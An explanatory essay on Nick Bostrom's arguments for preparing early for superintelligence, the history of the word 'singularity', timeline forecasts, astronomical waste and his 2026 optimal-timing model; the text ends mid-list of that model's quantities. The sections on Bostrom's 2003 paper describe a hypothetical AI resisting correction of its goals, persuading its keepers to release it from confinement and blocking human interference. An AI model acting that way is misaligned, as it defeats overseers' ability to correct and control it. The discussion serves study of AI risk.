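# Nick Bostrom's case for preparing for a technological singularity, and the optimists who expect it to come soon or go well

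## What a singularity is, and what it means to prepare for one or be optimistic about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, has argued since the late 1990s that one may come this century, that nobody can say when, and that people should therefore start early on making it safe. Others take the prospect as seriously but are more optimistic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045, and the heads of several AI companies describe it as close or already under way. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is substantive, but some of it arises because writers use the word "singularity" for quite different claims.

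### The terms

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom gives a similar preliminary definition and concedes that it is vague, as his critic Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, points out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and surveys of experts often ask instead about high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reports surveys that defined HLMI as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

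Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff that AI systems drive by improving AI systems. It need not be fast from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff could also happen without an explosion, since human engineers might make a large enough leap by themselves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

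Timelines are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and they are most useful as probabilities by date. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field whom Bostrom quotes, gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The 10% chance by 2030 matters most for deciding whether to prepare, and it is lost if the forecast is reduced to "2050".

### Good's argument and Vinge's date

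The mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the central argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

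The argument depends heavily on its middle step, that a better designer will produce a better machine. This holds only if the next improvement is not too much harder than the last, but Good simply asserted that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also didn't say how fast it would be. He guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear in the twentieth century, and he was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on that guess. Bostrom's work developed around Good's proviso about docility.

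Good never used the word "singularity", as *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* notes. An early use is from 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann was talking about the pace of technology in general. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word to minds greater than human ones, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists a 1983 article he wrote for *Omni* magazine as its earliest citation.

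Vinge made the case at length at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer might become intelligent, a large network might, people might link themselves closely enough to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on hardware, and in his published essay, *Technological Singularity*, he based his forecast mainly on its steady progress. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, though he acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his outer bound of 2030 has not yet passed. He was bleak about what would follow. "Shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended," he wrote, in his best-known line, which is quoted in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge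 Predicts "The Singularity"*.

### Three claims under one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. This exasperated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had been writing about the subject since his teens, and he sorted the ideas into three schools (Yudkowsky 2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people are mistaken to expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will cross a given threshold.

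Vinge belongs to the *event horizon* school, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything humans have produced. In its strong form, the claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it will do. The school's analogy is that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play chess as well as Deep Blue does.

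The third school, the *intelligence explosion*, began with Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and that the process then continues at the speed of transistors until it reaches physical limits.

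The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computing power through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. The event horizon school must object that no one can predict what happens after that arrival. The explosion school must object that the forecast is far too slow, because human engineers set the pace of the trend it extends.

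Bostrom had drawn part of the same distinction in an earlier FAQ on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He described the singularity as a point at which the curve of progress becomes nearly vertical and the world changes almost beyond recognition in months, days or even hours. He wrote that whether anyone can predict what comes afterwards is a separate question that needs its own argument. He was right to keep the two apart, since the strong event horizon claim would undermine both his project and the optimists' hopes. If nothing about the aftermath is predictable, nobody can say that safety work now will help or that things will turn out well. The chess example is weaker than it looks, however, because a poor player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Knowing a system's goal helps you predict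 the outcome even when you can't predict the steps, which is why people who prepare for superintelligence care so much about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

### Why Bostrom dropped the word

On the first page of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that go by the name of the singularity. A few pages later he explains that people have used the term confusedly, in many different senses, and that it has picked up "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings have no bearing on his argument, so he uses "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead. Yudkowsky came to a similar view and told readers of his own site to forget the word.

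Bostrom also distances himself from arguments that extrapolate from past growth. He reports estimates by the economist Robin Hanson of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Each transition shortened the doubling time by a factor of between 140 and 250, and another of the same size would reduce it to about two weeks. The accelerating-change school relies on this sort of evidence. Bostrom finds it suggestive, but he says that he puts little weight on it and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously does not need curve-fitting. Kurzweil uses curve-fitting to predict a date for the singularity, while Bostrom relies on I. J. Good's loop, which provides no date.

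### Who is a singularitarian

The meaning of "singularitarian" has changed as much as that of "singularity". Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus among the Extropians, a transhumanist group, coined the word in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. It didn't catch on quickly. Ten years later, when More (2001) updated a glossary of words the group had coined, he had an entry for "singularity" but listed "singularitarian" among the obvious words he had not yet added.

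By then Yudkowsky had asked Potts for the word "singularitarian", and Potts had agreed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) changed its meaning from a believer to an activist, "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Later summaries often soften this to someone who acts to make the singularity go well. The text partly supports that reading, since one of its four defining principles, Globalism, excludes anyone who wants a private singularity, for example by becoming the first uploaded mind and leaving everybody else behind. But the goal was to bring about greater-than-human intelligence, and soon. Yudkowsky's companion document, *The Plan to Singularity*, gave 2010 as the target date and 2005 as a better one.

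Yudkowsky argued for hurrying because he thought someone would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could only choose which came first. He most feared war with nanotechnology, and thought an intelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay, he argued, would not change that choice, and it would condemn people already alive to die of old age (he put deaths worldwide at 150,000 a day). Enforcing a delay would also drive the work into secret laboratories, probably those of rogue states or terrorists. His argument did not require much confidence that a superintelligence would turn out well. He even wrote that one certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal worth sharing, as a less pointless end than old age or war.

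In the same text he recalls having once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, in a way that people would recognise as kindness and love. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in July 2000, and within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence. His work moved from building powerful AI to building what he called Friendly AI, but he still favoured speed after safety had become the main problem. When he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he mentioned Friendly AI and acknowledged that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people, yet he still said that humanity's best chance lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible".

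The meaning of "Singularitarian" kept changing. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, which requires no action. *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, records that others used it for anyone who predicts a singularity, and that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". By 2014 few people wanted the label, according to Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014).

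The British futurist David Wood calls himself a singularitarian and prints the word on his business card, as he says in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* gives his recommendations for making a profoundly positive outcome more likely than a harmful one. Bostrom is a singularitarian only in the sense that he also wants to improve the odds of a good outcome. He hopes that by the time an intelligence explosion becomes feasible, people will have learned enough to "make the detonation survivable", and people can work toward that without wanting the explosion to happen sooner.

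### Near, and good

"Optimist" can also mean two things. An optimist about timing believes the singularity is near and sees that as good news, while an optimist about outcome believes it will probably be good for people, whenever it comes. Someone might expect a very good result but not until 2150, or expect superintelligence in five years and dread it. Vinge, for example, gave earlier dates than Kurzweil but expected the singularity to end the human era. Yudkowsky went from hope to alarm because he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would value, which doesn't depend on when it arrives.

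Two questions therefore sort the people in this debate better than any label.

| | Is it near? | Will it go well without special effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Nobody knows | No |
| Kurzweil | Yes, by 2045 | Largely, though he calls the period neither utopian nor dystopian |
| AI company leaders | Yes, and some say it has begun | They call it manageable, which still leaves work to do |
| Sceptics | No, or never | The question hardly arises |

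Views within each row differ. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is accelerating change, and someone could accept it while denying that Good's intelligence explosion has started. The sceptics also differ. Gordon Moore, whose observation about the growth of computing power Kurzweil's school relies on, held that a singularity will never occur, while the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to Kurzweil's date. Wilks criticises Bostrom's method, saying that he declares AI dangerous without a detailed diagnosis of how the field works or what it has achieved.

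In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the expert surveys of the day put too little probability on late dates, so his own timeline was, if anything, longer than those of the experts he cited. He also thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both somewhat more likely than those experts did, and middling ones less likely, so his view is not simply pessimistic. Part of his alarm comes from not knowing the date. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes him comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb, with "little idea when the detonation will occur".

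## Bostrom's argument for preparing without knowing the date

Bostrom (2014) opens *Superintelligence* with *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock of sparrows, resting after days of nest-building, imagines how easy life would be with an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes sending scouts to find an abandoned owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, objects, asking whether they should learn how to tame an owl before they bring one home. Pastus answers that taming an owl sounds very difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to look, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon find that Pastus was right about the difficulty, especially with no owl to practise on. They carry on anyway,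 afraid that the others will come back with an egg before they have an answer.

Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle. He is fair to Pastus, whose practical point is that it is hard to learn to tame an owl you don't have. The sparrows who stay behind find this to be true, and it is still one of the best objections to early safety work. But Pastus is wrong to put finding an egg before learning to tame an owl, because nobody in the flock knows when a scout will find one, or whether the owl will take long enough to grow up for the sparrows to learn taming from scratch.

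### The premises

Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, quotes Bostrom's shortest version of the argument, which is that humanity may have "an extremely difficult problem with an unknown time to solve it", and that humanity's entire future may depend on the solution. The full argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and it is not unlikely this century.
2. Nobody can predict its date with precision.
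3. The last stage, from human-level AI to superintelligence, may leave people little time to react.
4. A good outcome is not automatic.
5. Making the outcome good is a hard problem that may need long work.
6. The stakes are very large.
7. So people should start the work before they know the date.

Starting safety work early lowers the risk of finishing too late, even if the date of human-level AI is unknown. Nilsson gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. If safety work takes twenty years, people who start in 2010 finish in 2030, with a 10% chance of being too late. If they wait until 2030 to start, they finish in 2050, and the chance of being too late rises to 50%.

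In this example, starting in 2010 would gain nothing if safety work took six months, or if nobody could do any of it without a superintelligence to study. The argument also depends on a real probability of an early date, not on uncertainty itself. Someone who knew that superintelligence was five years away would have a stronger case for starting now, and someone who knew that it was three hundred years away would have a much weaker one.

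### How his dates changed

Bostrom (1998) first argued for a real probability of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he wrote in 1997. He outlined a case for expecting it within the first third of the 21st century by asking how much computing a human brain does and when computers would match it.

His larger estimate counts every signal between brain cells. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses (connections to other neurons), which makes 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Each synapse carries about 10² signals a second, so the brain sends 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. Bostrom allowed about 5 bits per signal, which gives:

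10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. The smaller estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the human retina with the computing a robot needs to detect edges in an image, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Bostrom attributed the thousandfold difference to redundancy. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so an efficient program might not have to simulate each one.

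He then applied Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at fairly regular intervals. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings, which Bostrom expected between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether a doubling takes 12 or 18 months. For the larger estimate he gave 2015 to 2024. Those dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes a little over 17 doublings; computers would reach 10¹⁷ a year or two sooner. He expected leading AI laboratories to get machines this powerful up to ten years after the best supercomputers reached the same speed.

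The hardware forecast held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005, and supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ in the second half of the 2010s. Bostrom's software forecast had much less evidence behind it. He guessed that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them, which he called "a wild guess". He argued that the job might be smaller than it looks, because the cortex seems to start out as a flexible, general-purpose mechanism. When researchers routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. So engineers might need only a few learning rules and a reasonable starting structure.

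Bostrom was right to expect more from systems that learn than from systems that engineers fill with facts by hand, but he was wrong about how they would be trained. He thought backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, worked well only up to a few thousand neurons. AI companies now use it to train vastly larger networks, and they did not have to wait for neuroscientists to explain the brain.

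He added four postscripts to the paper. In 1998 and 2000 he reported that hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead, and he proposed reading Moore's law as describing how much computing a given sum of money buys. In October 2005 he noted that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate neurons in much finer detail, implied a figure of about 2 × 10¹⁹ for a whole brain, a hundred times his own upper estimate. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because someone could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%, but he still wanted people to take the possibility seriously.

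Bostrom (2000) had already made a more cautious version of the argument in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He admitted that the history of AI was "littered with broken promises" and that the problem might be too difficult for human brains ever to solve. But he argued that people who picture 2050 without human-level AI are also making a big assumption. Assuming conservatively that computing power doubles every two years, he expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate of the brain's computing power before 2019. He described two routes to the software. Engineers could copy the brain's learning mechanisms and educate the result like a toddler, or they could scan a preserved brain in fine detail and simulate it, which would not require understanding how higher thought works. He concluded that the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years deserved serious attention.

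A critic can accept all of this and still ask where the probability comes from. Brains prove that general intelligence is possible, but their existence doesn't show when engineers will build it, and hardware trends predict only when computers will be fast enough. In the years after 2005, hardware had already passed Moravec's estimate, but general AI did not follow. Bostrom's best reply is that he doesn't need a high probability. In *Superintelligence*, he says the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if people knew its probability to be moderately small. His conclusion therefore requires a weaker premise than "not unlikely this century."

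Bostrom also notes that since the 1940s, forecasters have often placed human-level machines about twenty years away, and that the date has moved back by a year every year. He suggests they like twenty years because it is near enough to attract attention, far enough away for several unknown breakthroughs to happen first, and close to the length of career that a typical forecaster has left. In 2014 he concluded only that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He based this on expert opinion, including a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller.

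By 2025 Bostrom was saying that nobody could rule out superintelligence within a year or two. That is the earliest date he thought people should prepare for, and his best guess could still be much later. He had also become more confident about where AI was heading, and in September 2025, according to Al-Sibai in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, he thought the world was on track towards AGI.

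So his dates have changed a good deal since 1998, but his advice has hardly changed. The advice still depends on evidence, because it would fail if an early arrival became very improbable. This answers a sceptic who suspects that he would recommend the same thing whatever the evidence. A better objection is that if both 2027 and 2127 are possible, the claim that nobody can predict the date gives no guidance about which to prepare for, and the two call for different work.

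The philosopher Toby Ord offered an answer to this in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. His median date for AI that could take over the world, or at least double the pace of scientific progress, is 2038, but he can't rule out that it will arrive within nine months. He says broad uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick whichever date is most convenient. He thinks governments should hedge against early arrival and also begin slow projects, such as treaties and new institutions, that will only help if it comes late.

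Two AI forecasters who disagree about dates reached a similar conclusion in a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil gives a probability of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough that the world needs a plan. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand has much less reason to start preparing now.

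### How little time the last stage may leave

The case for preparing before human-level AI arrives is much stronger if superintelligence follows quickly. Bostrom's early papers give two reasons to expect it to, and these imply different speeds.

One is faster hardware. In the 1998 paper he pointed out that if processor speed doubles in 18 months, an AI that matches a person will think twice as fast by then, even if nobody improves its software. In the 2000 paper he calculated that, with a doubling every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years (seven doublings multiply speed by 128). That would be a huge change, but people would have years to see it coming.

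The other reason is that AI systems could improve AI systems, as Good had argued. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought that getting from existing technology to human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and wrote that the final transition might take "a matter of days rather than years". Copying makes this more plausible. When one person becomes a great chemist, everyone else still has to study chemistry, but engineers can load one AI's learned abilities into another with almost no effort. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Bostrom (2011) were more guarded about the pace in *The Intelligence Explosion*, where they suggested that human-level AI might come this century and lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

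Bostrom acknowledged in 2000 that improvements might become harder to find, and he saw no clear way to predict whether they would. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives more specific reasons for doubt. Developers have plenty of human work to train an AI on but no examples of superhuman work, so it is easier to improve an AI within the human range than beyond it. Genius also requires many skills at once, while an AI may beat experts at one task and fail absurdly at another. The essay defines a "Bostromian superintelligence gap" as the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. If that gap is long, people will have time to learn from human-level systems before they face anything stronger.

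Bostrom now thinks that AI has developed in a more favourable way than it might have. In an interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he contrasts the steady progress of recent years with a sudden discovery that leads to superintelligence in a very short time. Such a discovery would have left people much less time to prepare, and he thinks it would have been far harder to interest anyone in alignment. Steady progress weakens the worry about an intelligence explosion without warning, but the final stage could still be fast. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act. Bostrom's argument requires only that a short final stage be a serious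 possibility. He later put the question into an equation, and the section "How much warning there would be" weighs the evidence.

### Why a good outcome would take work

Bostrom's 2003 paper on ethical issues contains an early version of his most famous example. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He deliberately chose an absurd goal because people tend to assume that a very intelligent mind would have sensible aims. He thought that treating AI as if it were human was one of the main sources of confusion about it.

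One reason for hope is that ethics may be a matter of knowledge, in which case a superintelligence should be better at it than people are. Bostrom accepts this much, and adds that people could then avoid writing out every goal in detail. They could ask the machine to work out what they would have wanted if they had thought about it for a very long time. But the machine wouldn't necessarily be motivated to give them what they wanted, and its designers would have to build in that motivation before they could trust its answers.

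He also argued that a system's first goals matter so much because the system would have reason to keep them. Suppose its top goal is X and it could change that goal to Y. It would judge the change by X, and since it would do less for X after the change, it would have reason to refuse. If X were friendliness, the system would therefore tend to stay friendly. As Bostrom puts it, a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. If X were making paperclips, the system would resist correction for the same reason. In later work he based the argument on the claims that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence and that most goals give a system reasons to seek resources and protect itself.

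Today's AI systems are the most obvious evidence against this argument. In 2003, Bostrom imagined developers writing a single explicit goal into an AI, and he recommended doing so because it would make a friendly goal stable. Developers instead train today's systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and the results mostly seem helpful and well-mannered. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed how reassuring this should be, and Patel describes it as an important crux of their disagreement. Bostrom acknowledges that current systems understand human concepts, but he told Watson that alignment was still far from solved and that the risk remained considerable.

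Bostrom's 2003 paper describes several ways that creating a superintelligence could go wrong. The builders could make a system that serves only themselves. A well-meaning team could make a mistake in designing its goals. Or the machine could give people a world that looks desirable at first but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Confining the system wouldn't necessarily help, because it might persuade its keepers to release it. People may not get a second attempt, since the first superintelligence could be powerful enough to stop anyone from interfering with its goals.

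None of this proves that people need decades to solve the problem, and Pastus's objection is strongest on this point. In 2003, researchers had nothing like the machine they worried about. Work on an unknown design can easily be wasted, and some of it probably was, since much early thinking assumed systems with explicit goals. But scientists often study machines before they can build them, and they learned a good deal about quantum computers this way.

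Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski told this story in a 2016 talk against Bostrom's argument, and explained that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. His explanation supports Bostrom's case, because nobody knows comparable laws for superintelligent systems that would allow a similar calculation.

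The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* explains that Bostrom left the fable without an ending because he believes humanity is still hunting for the egg. Arguably, the flock has now brought home several owlets, today's AI systems, and started to practise on them. This answers part of Pastus's objection, but methods that work on an owlet may not work on an owl. According to Tom Reed's account, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told an interviewer in June 2026 that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would survive the transition from human-level to superhuman systems. He thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Other experts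 give far lower figures, but the missing evidence he describes is a problem even if they are right.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's case for the size of the stakes comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper about what is lost by delaying advanced technology. It begins with an argument that seems to favour haste. Such technology could one day support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen.

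He estimated how many. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With mature technology, a civilisation might draw 10⁴² operations per second of computing from each star. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the upper figure from his 1998 paper, the supercluster could run

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each simulated person lives for about a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. His more conservative estimate, which doesn't require software to have a mind, assumes 10¹⁰ biological people around each star and still gives a loss of about 10¹⁴ potential lives per second.

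Bostrom argues that people should aim to make technology as safe as possible, rather than develop it as fast as possible. He is writing here for utilitarians who take an impersonal view, meaning they judge a choice by all the lives it makes possible, including those of people not yet conceived. Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future would last a billion years, one percentage point of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years. Any delay people could realistically cause would be far shorter.

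Safety outranks speed in Bostrom's argument because of how long the future could last, not how many people it could hold. The number of lives increases the loss from delay and the benefit of safety in the same proportion, so it cancels out. If the future would last only a thousand years, a percentage point of safety would be worth ten years of delay, and haste would become a serious alternative. So someone who doubts that people could ever settle other galaxies can still accept Bostrom's ranking, provided they think civilisation could last a very long time at home.

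Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity dies out and never expands, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom meant nearly the reverse, the loss from delaying that expansion.

People who reject the impersonal view have the strongest objection to the argument. A person-affecting view judges a choice by what it does to people who already exist. On that view, no one is harmed by never being conceived, so the 10³⁸ lives don't count. Delay does great harm, though, because people alive today will die while they wait for technology that might have saved them. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that speed would matter much more on such a view. In 2026 he compared an average of 40 remaining years of life with a possible 1,400, a gain that could justify a very high risk of extinction, according to Exame's *Arriscar a extinção para viver 1.400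 anos?* (2026).

Many people also distrust arguments that rest on huge numbers in general. If 10³⁸ lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of saving them can outweigh any ordinary good, such as curing a disease, and they take that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The case for preparing does not have to rest on such numbers. Extinction would kill about eight billion people who are alive now, and a substantial chance of that would make the stakes very large on either view. The two views differ on how long it is worth waiting for more safety.

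### Which technology should come first

People who accept that they should start preparing early still have to decide what to speed up. Bostrom doubted that they could stop AI development. In 1998 he argued that every step towards superintelligence brings large economic rewards, that there is also a strong military motive, and that there is no natural stopping point. He expected someone to build superior machines even if nobody could guarantee that they would be harmless.

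He therefore considered the order in which technologies arrive. In the paper on ethical issues he compared superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both in turn, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could help people deal with nanotechnology. He concluded that developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimise the overall risk.

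This is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, which he published in the same year, although it sounds like the opposite. He wanted speed only because he thought it would reduce the total risk, so the case for speed depends on how much danger hurrying adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a superintelligence built later, with more preparation, carries a 20% risk. The combined risk of the slow route is 10% plus 20% of the remaining 90%, or 28%. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if it keeps the risk from superintelligence below 28%, which is why "with great care" and "as soon as possible" can conflict. By 2014 Bostrom put far more weight on care.

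The general principle is differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons. Relative speed matters because a government that can't prevent a dangerous invention may still be able to have the defence ready first. For AI, this would mean advancing alignment research faster than the power of the systems it has to control. The principle also explains Bostrom's 2011 remark, recalled in Infobae's *Nick Bostrom, filósofo sueco* (2026), that progress is the last thing we need when we are going in the wrong direction.

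Protective technologies can be hard to identify in practice. Researchers developed ways of training language models on human feedback partly as safety work, to make the models do what people want. The same methods made the models much better products, which attracted money and customers to the companies that were building more powerful models. Anyone who funds safety research has to consider how much it will also speed up AI development.

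Leaving the safety work until AI can do most of it is a serious option, because AI systems already help with research, and work that takes people ten years today might take much less time later. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that people can't hand over two kinds of challenge to an aligned superintelligence, those that arise before it exists and those where the opportunity to act closes early. Alignment is the clearest case, since an aligned superintelligence can only help after someone has aligned it. Less powerful systems might help researchers get that far, but people would need a way to check those systems' work before the last stage began.

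## Bostrom's 2026 argument about how long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long people should hold back a superintelligence once they are able to build one. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Bypass surgery might kill the patient today, but without it a small daily risk of a heart attack adds up. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how fast surgeons are improving and how long the patient can last. Bostrom rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

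The disease in this analogy is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing. Yudkowsky argued for haste on similar grounds in 2000. He and Nate Soares now want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and have written a book about it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

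The paper takes a person-affecting view throughout, so future generations don't count. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He thinks these matter but would obscure some simpler points.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers two options, launching a superintelligence immediately or never launching one. Bostrom gives the average living person about 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

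(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the 1,400 figure would become 60, and the limit on x would drop to 33%.

The 97% figure reflects only average life expectancy. At a 96% risk, life expectancy after the decision to launch is 56 years, more than the 40 expected without superintelligence, but by far the most likely result is that everyone dies at once. When a reader objected to the figure in the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading.

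That average also assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten got it, life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for medicine they wouldn't get. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom says that who benefits is outside the paper's scope, but the case for launching depends on it.

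### When waiting stops paying

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom uses these quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- P₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
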